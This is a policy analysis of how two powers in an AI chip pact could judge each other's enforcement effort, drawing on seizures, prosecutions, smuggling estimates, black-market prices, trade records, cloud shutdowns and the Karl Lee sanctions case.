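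The problem is worse when only a joint result is visible, such as the number of chips reaching third parties worldwide. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) covers this case, and Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) works through the proof. Suppose two partners share all of their joint result, and each is working as hard as is best for the pair. If one partner works slightly less, the effort it saves is worth about as much to it as the pair loses. Call that amount 1. To deter a partner from slacking, its share has to fall by at least 1 whenever the joint result falls by 1. Since nobody knows who slacked, both shares have to fall by at least 1, or 2 in total. But there is only 1 less to share, so no way of dividing the result can deter both partners from slacking.

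The partners can solve this by letting some of the value leave the partnership. In the seizure example, both could pay a penalty of more than 4 whenever the year's total fell short of two seizures. A shirker would then end up with less than the 6 it gets by working. The penalties must not go to the other partner, because two equal payments would cancel out. In a company, the owner can collect them, which Holmström sees as an advantage of firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers.

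A pact between two great powers has no authority above it to collect a joint fine. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, the two partners would themselves run the top council. Such a fine would also punish an honest partner for the other's shirking or for bad luck. If both were already shirking, neither could reach the target of two seizures alone, so the fine would give neither a reason to start enforcing.

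Scher and colleagues expect each power to act for its own sake. In the example, this would raise the value of a seizure from 10 to 15, so either partner would make the seizure alone, even though it takes 14. That value is plausible for a large cluster close to a dangerous training run, but much less so for a box of 100 chips that may never end up in such a cluster. If the same shipment passes through both partners' ports, one seizure is enough, so each still has a reason to wait for the other.

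A partner has reasons to cheat on both restraint and enforcement, but only with enforcement can it blame the other partner for the failure. If chips leave an American factory, pass through a Chinese port and end up with a third party, each partner can blame the other. If an undeclared cluster is running on Chinese soil, the Chinese government was clearly responsible for preventing it.

### The best evidence is in secret files

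A partner accused of shirking could in principle answer by opening its files. They would show which tips officers received, which containers they chose to open, whom they followed, and why they dropped a case. Governments everywhere keep much of this secret, often for good reasons. Informants may be killed if exposed. Smugglers who know how customs officers pick containers will avoid the features that attract attention. Uncharged suspects have a claim to privacy, and a leak can wreck a prosecution.

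How much a partner must keep secret depends on how it made its seizures. GAO examined a sample of 136 large drug seizures to see whether officials had specific advance intelligence, such as from informants or investigations. The Coast Guard had it in eight of nine cocaine cases and eight of ten marijuana cases, while customs officers checking commercial cargo had it in only one of ten cocaine cases and one of eight marijuana cases. The sample was not meant to represent all seizures. But cargo seizures are the closest match to seizures of smuggled chips, and if most chip seizures also came from routine searches, a partner could disclose a fair part of its records without exposing any sources.

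The records may also not exist. GAO found that the drug agencies recorded their successes but not the operations that failed. Nobody could tell how often a tip had led to nothing, or how many staff hours had gone into each attempt. Those figures would distinguish effort from luck. A pact could require both partners to record them from the start, which would take little work, though each partner would be reporting on its own effort.

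Refusing inspectors access is suspicious when they are checking a partner's own restraint, but governments are expected to keep police and intelligence files closed, so a partner that shirks enforcement can refuse without standing out. Suppose an honest partner would refuse to open a file nine times out of ten and a shirking partner would always refuse. If the other partner initially thought honesty and shirking equally likely, a refusal would raise the probability of shirking only to 53%.

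Friendly governments share a good deal of information. The cocaine database relies on regular contributions from foreign partners, and its data are not classified, although McSweeney notes that the user's manual is. Sharing would be much harder for the United States and China. Today's smuggled chips go to China, so American files on chip smugglers partly describe how to catch people supplying Chinese buyers. If Washington shared those files, it would reveal its methods to the country it had been using them against.

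Data centres also hold secrets, such as a company's code and models, but the question for inspectors there is narrow. Engineers can try to build equipment that confirms a declared job without revealing its contents, as Baker and colleagues propose. It is hard to imagine similar equipment for a customs investigation. An officer may have left a container shut because nothing looked wrong, because the shift was ending, or because a superior had said not to open it. Often only the first reason would appear in the file, even if another was the real one.

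### Where the ranking reverses

All of this assumes that the violators are hidden and their number unknown, which is not always true. Suppose both governments know of a data centre with 50,000 chips, run by a private company on Chinese soil, and the pact requires China to close it. There is no unknown total to estimate, deterrence hardly matters, and the only question is whether the site stops running. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even where every subtler form of monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from one point. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles. That is almost an advantage for judging effort, because if a site keeps running when it is technically easy to shut down, somebody probably allowed it.

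The chip industry has more targets of this kind. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They also judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If a partner promised to put inspectors in a named factory, or to stop it shipping to certain countries, the other partner could verify much of that promise by visiting the factory. Both measures enforce the agreement against third parties, and they would probably be easier to verify than a partner's claim to have no secret clusters of its own.

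That claim is very hard to test once the clusters are small. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and conclude that, as a violation requires less computing, finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable. Epoch AI's count includes about 4.5 million chips that it did not trace to a particular company. Some of these belong to well-known smaller companies, but 4.5 million chips would be enough for about 280,000 clusters of 16 chips, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

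A partner could also split its project among small clusters. Baker and colleagues expect this would make searches for undeclared sites less effective, but that whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements would remain useful. If developers could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, monitoring equipment designed for AI chips would be of little use.

A cheat who experiments on small clusters may still want a large, monitored data centre for the final training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs at monitored sites for undeclared methods. This might expose a secret research programme even if nobody finds its building, but not if the cheat never needs the larger site.

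When the target is the same, such as a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, a partner's enforcement effort is normally harder to verify than its restraint. To catch a partner breaking the agreement itself, the other side has to find the cluster and link it to the partner. To catch it neglecting enforcement, the other side has to find a third party's cluster and show that the partner could reasonably have found or stopped it. A partner's action against a large, known site is easier to verify than its own restraint with small, hidden ones, but that comparison involves different targets.

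The exception is a cluster that one partner has already found. Suppose American intelligence learns that a private firm in Shenzhen has 1,000 undeclared chips, and sends China a case referral with the address. China can no longer say that it didn't know, and American officials can watch what happens to the firm. If the Chinese government were hiding a cluster of the same size on a naval base, its own restraint would be much harder to verify than its effort against the firm, because it would also control access to the base.

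How often such cases arise depends on how many forbidden projects are big enough for both partners to know about. At the rate of progress in training methods that Scher and Thiergart cite, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Both partners would know about few sites of that size unless somebody had searched for them.

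## What do chip seizures, prices and trade records say about a partner's effort?

For projects that neither government knows about, each partner would have to judge the other's effort from proxy indicators, such as seizures or prices, because it can't observe that effort directly. In chip interdiction, some indicators measure inputs, which are the money and officers a government commits. Others measure what those officers visibly do, such as seizing goods and charging smugglers. The rest measure leakage, meaning the chips that still get through.

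Nearly all of today's figures come from the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. They show how each indicator behaves, but because China is the destination of that trade rather than a partner in stopping it, they don't show how hard it would work to enforce a pact.

### Budgets and officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces American export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, put BIS's budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. Adjusted for inflation, enforcement funding had fallen over seven years, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new chip controls had added to the work. The White House had asked Congress to give BIS $313 million for the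 2026 fiscal year. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, one of whom covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia.

Figures like these mainly show what a partner can't be doing. A single officer can't visit every data centre between Bangkok and Sydney, whatever the government promises. Higher figures are much weaker evidence of what a partner is doing, because the money may go to other duties. Matt Borman, a former senior Commerce official, joked that BIS spent 100% of its time on Russia, another 100% on China and another 100% on everything else.

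An agency's budget can also understate the effort. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), which announced a chip case in October, includes comments from officials at BIS, the FBI and the Pentagon's criminal investigative service. A foreign government that counted only BIS officers would miss the FBI and Pentagon staff.

The effect of an enforcement budget depends partly on how much smugglers can spend. Grunewald and Fist estimate that AI chip smugglers can probably spend over 15 times as much on their operations as BIS can on enforcing the chip controls. If chip prices rose, smugglers' profits would rise too, and they could outspend a partner's officers by even more although the partner kept its promised budget.

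A pact would do better to count work that only chip enforcement requires, such as end-use checks. These are official visits to confirm that exported goods are in the place and with the user listed in their paperwork. The other partner could send someone along. Chinese law and an agreement between the United States and China reportedly limit investigations inside China by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so a pact would need new access rules before it could count visits there.

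### Penalties and prosecutions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* lists three large penalties between July 2025 and June 2026. The chip-design toolmaker Cadence paid $95 million, the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million, and the German company Bosch $36 million. The penalties total $383 million, about seven times the annual enforcement budget, but none of the cases involved smuggled AI chips.

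The penalties, imposed in 2026, also came long after the offences. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments to China in 2021 and 2022, and Bosch began its shipments to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Because the violations were up to six years old, the penalties don't show much about how vigorously officials were enforcing the rules in 2026. Bosch had also reported itself, so its case is weaker evidence that officials were searching hard.

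Criminal prosecutions are more direct evidence of a partner's effort. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five federal cases as of 1 December. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker that is not itself a defendant, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a company in South-East Asia. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, while a Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty in November. With the $300 million case announced in October, the alleged total exceeds $2.8 billion.

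That total depends heavily on what one counts and on the discovery of a single scheme. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Super Micro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, which would cut the two-case total to about $810 million. Epoch AI puts the whole Super Micro scheme at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,776 in a case against a company called Hao Global and 126 in a case in Tampa. If investigators had uncovered Hao Global but missed Super Micro, they would have looked about 80 times less productive that year by this measure, though they might have done just as much work.

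On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors Office in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. These figures are more useful than a seizure count, which doesn't show how much smugglers attempted, because they give both the size of the consignment and the number that allegedly got through. A pact could require both partners to report every case in this form. The resulting success rate for enforcement would still be too high, because it would leave out schemes that nobody discovered.

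Changes in the law also change the number of cases. In one Los Angeles case, the paperwork gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and at the time exports to neither country needed a licence. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Officers can now stop shipments that they would have had to let through in October, so seizures could rise in 2027 without any extra enforcement effort. A January 2026 rule could lower the number of cases, because it allows case-by-case licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and a licensed sale is no longer a violation.

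Politics can affect when a government acts. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that President Trump was setting off to meet President Xi on the day the November rule came out. Morrison Foerster notes that observers also expected intense scrutiny from Congress. Neither fact makes the rule insincere, but a burst of activity just before a summit or a hearing is weak evidence of steady enforcement.

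Under the November rule, the United States also judges how well other governments enforce, as each partner in a pact would have to do. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department promises to monitor "countries that tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. The rule's summary gives no test for distinguishing toleration from bad luck.

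Friendly relations can easily affect how a government judges a partner's enforcement. In July 2026 BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. It cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States and its support for an American operation. An outsider can't tell how much each reason counted. Hostility could affect judgements of a rival's enforcement just as much.

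### Estimating how many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimated how many AI chips smugglers took into China in 2024. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals.

One part of their model covers small traders. Reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips online and verified 25 of them. The model therefore assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. The other part covers front companies that operate as cloud providers, buy large volumes from server makers and send some of the chips on to China. Combining the two parts gave a median of about 140,000 chips,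 with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips or servers. Based on the sellers who stated their stock, the listings implied about 100,000 H100s. Some listings were probably fake, and large deals seldom go through such sites, so this estimate's close match with the model may be partly luck.

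Epoch AI's newer estimate, from April 2026, is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averaged two estimates, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on sales inside China.

The supply-chain estimate starts from alleged cases that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then has to guess what share of all smuggling these cases represent. Based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, it considers 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of about 25%. The alleged cases would imply a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents at 10% and about 350,000 at 80%. Adjusting for false allegations and failed deliveries lowers this method's median estimate to 530,000.

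The Super Micro case alone accounts for half of the alleged total. If investigators had never pursued it, the alleged total would have been half as large, and so would the estimate of smuggling, unless analysts also lowered the assumed detection rate. A partner could therefore appear to have reduced smuggling by closing its investigations. For the same reason, the cocaine database made agencies look worse when they gathered better evidence.

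The estimates agree partly because they draw on some of the same work. Epoch AI borrowed much of its sales model from Grunewald and Fist, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure. Epoch AI's estimate also averages two calculations that use several of the same smuggling cases. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrowed the range, but an error in the shared evidence could affect both calculations, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

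Judging a partner's effort requires knowing the trend in smuggling, which is even harder to establish. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024 in H100-equivalents (480,000 against 159,000) but only 66% higher in number of chips (280,000 against 169,000), because smugglers had moved on to more powerful chips. The ranges for the two years overlap on both measures. Even H100-equivalents leave out memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out.

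Even a definite increase in smuggling wouldn't prove that enforcement had weakened. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. Buyers who could no longer get it legally had a new reason to turn to smugglers. Epoch AI attributes part of that year's growth in smuggling to changes like this, so tighter rules probably increased the number of violations.

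### What black-market prices show

If officers seize more shipments, smugglers have to charge more for those that arrive. Suppose a smuggler pays $30,000 for a chip and has no other costs. If officers seize a share *q* of the chips, the smuggler breaks even at a price of $30,000 ÷ (1 − *q*). The break-even price is $75,000 against the diligent customs service from the earlier example, which stops 60% of shipments, and about $35,300 against the shirking service, which stops 15%. The premiums over the legal price would be 150% and 18%, respectively.

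Premiums on smuggled chips vary a lot. Epoch AI reports that the chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case buyers paid $103 million for goods worth about $50 million, and in another they paid $230 million for goods worth $180 million. But Grunewald and Fist found that reported prices were not much higher than legal American prices, and that buyers in 2024 waited weeks, not months.

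The formula also gives an upper limit on the share of goods the smugglers expected to lose. If they at least broke even, that limit is about 22% at the lower of Epoch AI's two premiums and 51% at the higher one. The true shares were probably much smaller, since the price also covers transport, false paperwork, profit and the risk of prison. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported cases alone exceeded BIS's enforcement budget for the year.

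A high premium can also come from strong demand. Large-scale smuggling depends on contacts, and one smuggler credited his supply of thousands of chips to personal relationships with sales staff at server companies. When demand jumps, the few people with such contacts can raise their prices even if enforcement hasn't tightened. Over time, other smugglers should enter the trade and compete away some of that profit. They can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but may need much longer to find a willing supplier. A premium that lasts for years is therefore better evidence of enforcement than a sudden rise.

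Prices are more useful when combined with quantities. If the price rises and fewer chips arrive, smuggling has probably become harder. If both rise, demand has probably grown. A falling price with more chips arriving suggests weaker enforcement, while a fall in both suggests that buyers have lost interest or found a legal source.

The H20 episode roughly fits this pattern. During the ban, from April to July 2025, smugglers sold Chinese buyers AI chips worth more than $1 billion. One distributor said "There's no shortage", according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. When the United States lifted the ban, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. A price series is easy to misread without the dates of these rule changes.

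The November 2026 rule may push demand up again. It requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Some companies that lose their rented computing will presumably look for smuggled chips, so the premium could rise even if customs officers do nothing differently.

Prices would also be harder to find under a pact. Selling smuggled American chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise openly and reporters can call them. Both partners would presumably outlaw sales to forbidden projects, and the dealers would go into hiding. A partner could also order online platforms to delete the advertisements, which would make the trade look smaller without stopping any shipments.

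### Comparing trade records

Two countries normally record the same trade separately, one as exports and the other as imports. Comparing the two records is useful because a partner can falsify only its own. Suppose the first country reports sending $500 million worth of servers to the second, which reports receiving $300 million. The missing $200 million worth may have gone somewhere else, but it may also have been at sea at the end of the year or have entered the second country under another product code.

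Customs data have exposed large changes in trade routes. Grunewald and Fist cite a *Nikkei Asia* analysis that found that shipments of American chips from China to Russia grew from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan also bought far more from American chip companies after the invasion of Ukraine. These changes showed up as a sudden rise in recorded trade rather than a gap between two sets of records. The trade with Russia was visible because the exporters had declared it, but customs data can miss AI servers when dealers who expect trouble at the border label them as tea or toys.

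Trade records are also too coarse to reveal small violations. According to the data site World Trade Atlas, customs codes group AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and assembled computers. A rise in import value can also reflect higher prices instead of more goods. The firm imagined at the start would spend about $50 million on its 1,600 chips, a sum too small to stand out among a trading country's computer imports.

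Company sales figures have a similar weakness, because they may show where a company sent its invoice rather than where the goods went. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is still a fair reason for suspicion. It was 18% in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist doubt that the region needed so many chips, since investors had founded only 300 AI companies in all of South-East Asia over the previous 11 years.

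Customs records are more useful for estimating national totals than for finding diverted chips. Epoch AI launched a tool in October 2026 that uses these records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing. To find diverted chips, someone has to compare what a buyer received with what is in its data centres.

Bloomberg reporters compared imports with inventory for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips is large enough to matter, but it isn't proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them. Still, an inspector could look for those specific chips, which nobody can do with a discrepancy in national statistics.

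### What China's authorities can stop when they choose

If a government says it can't stop a trade, one can ask what it has stopped when its own interests were at stake. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume. Before the American ban, China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. A government that can block a trade of that size has considerable power over what its companies buy.

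But these were declared imports by large companies that need the government's goodwill. Telling a well-known company to stop ordering a product is much easier than finding a few hundred chips in a container of toys. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether black-market sales recovered after the Chinese restrictions, so the episode is weak evidence of how well China can fight smugglers.

The trade with Russia and the open sale of smuggled chips are also poor evidence of Chinese shirking, because the rules in both cases were American or allied ones that China had never promised to enforce. The H20 episode would be a reasonable benchmark for one kind of duty under a pact. If China promised to stop its large cloud companies from supplying a named foreign project, it could hardly claim it had no control over them.

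### Which combination separates effort from luck

The table lists the indicators with their most useful recent figures. The last column assumes the partner wants to look more diligent than it is.

| Indicator | Recent figure | What else moves it | How easily a partner could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Enforcement budget | About $55 million a year at BIS | Inflation, new duties, work by other agencies | Easily, by giving the money other tasks |
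| Officers abroad | Six in East, South and South-East Asia | Whether host countries let them work | Less easily, since the other partner can meet them |
| **Activity** | | | |
| Penalties | $383 million in three cases | Old offences, companies that report themselves | Fairly easily, by choosing when to settle |
| Prosecutions | 14 defendants in five American cases | One very large case, changes in the law | Fairly easily, by charging minor brokers |
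| Share of a known consignment that got through | 74 of 130 servers in the Taiwanese case | Tip-offs | With difficulty, if the other partner supplied the tip |
| **Leakage** | | | |
| Estimated total | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Demand, journalists' access, the number of investigations | Fairly easily, by investigating less |
| Black-market price | 1.3 and 2.1 times the manufacturer's price in two cases | Demand, legal alternatives, new chip models | With difficulty, though it can drive sellers out of sight |
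| National trade records | $51 million to over $570 million in a year, from China to Russia | Timing, prices, broad product codes | Only in its own half of the records |
| Chips delivered compared with chips found | 50,000 of 136,000 missing at Megaspeed | Moves between sites, errors in the inventory | With difficulty, if the other partner does the counting |

Price and leakage are the best measures to combine, because demand distorts them in opposite directions. When demand surges, the premium on smuggled chips rises, which suggests strict enforcement, but more chips are also smuggled in, which suggests lax enforcement. A slump in demand has the opposite effects. A premium that stays high while few chips get through is hard to explain unless the partner is enforcing the agreement.

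For example, almost equal numbers of shipments got past the diligent customs service in a year of high demand and the shirking one in a normal year, but the price could still distinguish them. The break-even price would be more than twice as high against the diligent service. In practice the gap would be less clear, because smugglers' profits would also affect the price.

Even together, price and leakage show only that somebody made smuggling difficult, and in a pact with two enforcers that could be either partner. Each would also need direct evidence of the other's work. The random container checks described earlier are the most promising source, because demand does not affect whether officers carry them out. If the officers open every container on the list but smuggled chips remain cheap and plentiful, the officers may be searching badly or letting goods go afterwards, or the smugglers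 may be using another route.

Comparing places can remove some of the remaining luck. The November 2026 rule allows this because it covers five countries from a known date. If server imports fall there and rise in neighbouring countries without legitimate new data centres to explain the increase, smugglers have probably changed their route. If imports fall everywhere, weaker demand is the more likely cause. Honest companies will also move some orders to avoid the paperwork, so analysts would have to check where the chips end up.

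Budgets and case totals are mainly useful as warnings. A partner with one officer for a whole region, or with no prosecutions in five years, should have to explain why, but a large budget or many cases should count little in its favor.

Chip seizures, prices and trade records work best as evidence for a regular trade with many shipments and many buyers. A single foreign project that buys 1,600 chips once, through an intermediary it trusts, creates no market price and hardly any trend. The partners' best evidence of each other's effort would then be what happened after one of them received a tip about that purchase.

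## How can outsiders tell whether a cloud was shut down or an offender punished?

Suppose the United States tells China that the firm imagined at the start is renting Chinese computing through a shell company, and names the man behind it. China replies that the cloud provider has closed the account and that the man is in prison. The reply may be true. To check that the account was closed, American officials would look for changes in a network, a building or a market. To check that the man was punished, they would need evidence from courts, prisons and company registers, which a government can hide more easily.

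### Four kinds of shutdown

A government can order a provider to cut off one customer, block a whole service, power down a site or remove its chips. The table lists the traces each order should leave and a rough guess at how long a provider would need to reverse it.

| Order | What an outsider could observe | What the outsider would miss | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off one customer | Almost nothing, unless the customer complains or runs a public service | The same customer renting again under another name | Minutes |
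| Block a service | The website or programming interface stops answering | Use inside the company, or by a few approved customers | Minutes |
| Power down a site | Lower power draw, less heat, staff looking for work | Chips that left the building beforehand | Hours or days |
| Remove the chips | Lorries, an empty hall, perhaps used chips for sale | Where the chips went, unless someone tracks serial numbers | Weeks |

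Cutting off one customer leaves the least evidence. Suppose the shell company rents 500 chips in a data centre that has 50,000. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, the site draws 60 megawatts and the 500 chips use 0.6 of them. Closing the account would lower the site's power use by 1% at most, and by nothing if another customer takes over the chips the next day. Yet a reasonable government would order only that account closed, because the site's other customers have done nothing wrong. So if nothing visible changes after a case referral, that is very weak evidence that the government is shirking.

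Anyone with an internet connection can test whether a public AI service still responds. Testing from several countries helps, since a provider can block users in some places and not others. But a firm training a forbidden model doesn't need a public service. Its engineers can log in over a private connection, which outsiders can't test without knowing the address.

A full power-down is much easier to see, at least at a large site. A fall from 60 megawatts to almost nothing should show up in the grid operator's data and in satellite heat images. A site with 1,600 chips draws only about 2 megawatts, so its closure could go unnoticed amid the normal variation in an industrial district. Observers would also have to keep watching, because an operator could shut down for a month and then restart. Even a lasting fall doesn't prove that the computing stopped, since the operator may have moved the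 chips to another building first.

Job and resale markets might help outsiders tell whether a cloud has shut down. An operator that has closed for good will normally lay off its technicians, so if it keeps advertising for night-shift engineers, something is probably still running. It will also want to sell its equipment. Under the MIRI draft, though, nobody could move or sell the chips without permission, so an absence of chips for sale would be consistent with either a real closure or a fake one.

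Rental prices are almost useless for checking a single case, because a site with 50,000 chips has only about 0.25% of the world's frontier chips, by Epoch AI's count. Enforcement could also move prices in either direction. Removing chips reduces supply and should raise rents slightly, while closing one account puts chips back on the market and should lower rents.

### Customers who come back under another name

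Closing an account does little good if the customer can rent somewhere else the same week. The best-documented rental chains today involve Chinese companies using American chips abroad. Many of these rentals are legal, and China is receiving the computing rather than helping to police it, but the chains still show what an outsider would have to trace.

According to Tom's Hardware, *The Wall Street Journal* found that chips Nvidia sold to Aivres, a Californian server maker, ended up with an operator in Jakarta. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, rents about 2,300 of them, and lawyers consider the arrangement legal. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes a less direct arrangement. The Chinese technology group Alibaba goes through a Singaporean shell company to use chips in Malaysia that belong to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the gap in its inventory.

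Ownership can be just as hard to see at the American end. On 25 November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers, Aivres and the San Jose data-centre company RiCloud AI, have Chinese owners. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, adds that Nvidia lists RiCloud AI as a preferred partner and counts sales to it as domestic American sales. Some of the chips that Chinese-owned firms bought in California were then leased or sold to companies in South-East Asia. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government accuses neither company of wrongdoing. Asia Times cites a *New York Times* finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026.

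Suppose a rental like INF Tech's broke a pact and the United States had promised to end it. The most visible step officials could take would do the least about the violation. They could press the Jakarta operator to drop the customer, which nobody outside would notice. They could bar Aivres from supplying the operator, which would show up in trade records months later. Or they could stop Nvidia from selling to Aivres, which would be very visible but would hit many lawful buyers. Either of the last two steps would leave the installed chips running.

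Enforcement is somewhat easier to carry out and verify when chips are leased rather than sold. A company that leases out chips still owns them, so officials can order the company to recall them, and the other partner can ask to see them back in the warehouse. After a sale, officials would have to pursue a new owner abroad.

The CBS investigation is mildly encouraging about what outsiders can find, because the reporters relied on corporate filings and court records. But the business relationships they examined went back to 2023, while by Scher and colleagues' figures, 2,300 H100s would need only about five days to reach the threshold for the MIRI ban, and INF Tech's chips are newer and faster than H100s.

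The provider is better placed than any outsider to notice a returning customer. If the shell company kept 500 chips busy day and night, and a new customer starts doing the same two days after the closure, the provider's logs will record the similar usage, along with payment details and log-in addresses. A pact could oblige providers to compare new customers with the closed account for 90 days after every closure and send the results to both partners. This would catch a customer who returned to the same provider, but catching one who moved to a competitor would require providers to pool their records, which they would dislike.

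A government may also own part of the provider. The Chinese state owns part of one of Nvidia's "core strategic partners" in South-East Asia, according to CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026). A partner that owned part of a cloud company would have more power to close an account there, but also more reason not to.

### The shutdown that everyone noticed

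In June 2026 a US government order led to a shutdown that was easy for outsiders to see. On 9 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21pm and complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

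A foreign government could have confirmed this shutdown in an afternoon. Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anyone with an account could also see that Fable 5 was gone. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so faking the shutdown would have meant persuading all of them to keep quiet.

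Even so, users could see only that the public had lost access. The order did not cover Anthropic's American employees, who could lawfully keep using both models internally, and did not require the company to delete the models or switch off any chips. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected American organisations. Somebody testing the public service that weekend would have found no change. Outsiders learned of the partial restart because the company and the government talked about it.

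Reopening is harder to judge than closing. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards, and a new filter now blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Department researchers also tested the safeguards. A foreign partner would have had to take all this on trust. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models in October, so the partner could not have checked the decision against a published standard either.

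A quiet order to a cloud provider would have none of these witnesses. The provider won't want to reveal that it served a forbidden project, the customer is already hiding behind a shell company, and investigators may want secrecy while they look for accomplices. Ordinary users would lose nothing. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the order had been carried out in full or ignored.

A partner might also lack a legal basis for cutting off a cloud customer. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that American regulators have classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and questions whether the Commerce Department had the authority to restrict foreigners' access to Fable 5 within the United States. A provider that wanted to keep its customer could make the same argument in court. A pact should therefore require both partners to pass a law that lets them cut off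 cloud customers.

### The case of Karl Lee

Punishment can be even harder to observe. An example is the long American pursuit of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman who calls himself Karl Lee. According to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023), Lee was a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014. He sold it gyroscopes, accelerometers, high-strength steel and graphite. His case resembles a joint pact more closely than chip smuggling does, because the UN sanctions on Iran's missile programme, unlike American export controls, bound China too.

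The United States first sanctioned Lee's company LIMMT in 2004. In April 2009 it sanctioned Lee himself, and on the same day a New York prosecutor charged him with 118 counts of misusing the city's banks. In April 2014 the United States brought federal charges, offered a $5 million reward and sanctioned eight more entities. King's College London's *Wanted* (2014) found that the eight names seemed to belong to only four companies.

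The US government also complained to China for years. In *The Chinese Phantom* (Giesen, Grüll and colleagues, 2023), former FBI analyst Aaron Arnold recalls that Lee's name kept coming up at summits. Chinese diplomats listened and asked for further reports, but Lee went on trading. According to the book, at least one American president raised the matter with Beijing personally. Arnold and his fellow investigators never established whether Lee worked alone or as a front for someone else, possibly the Chinese authorities. So after years of work by a specialised FBI unit, they still couldn't tell whether China was failing to stop a smuggler or protecting him.

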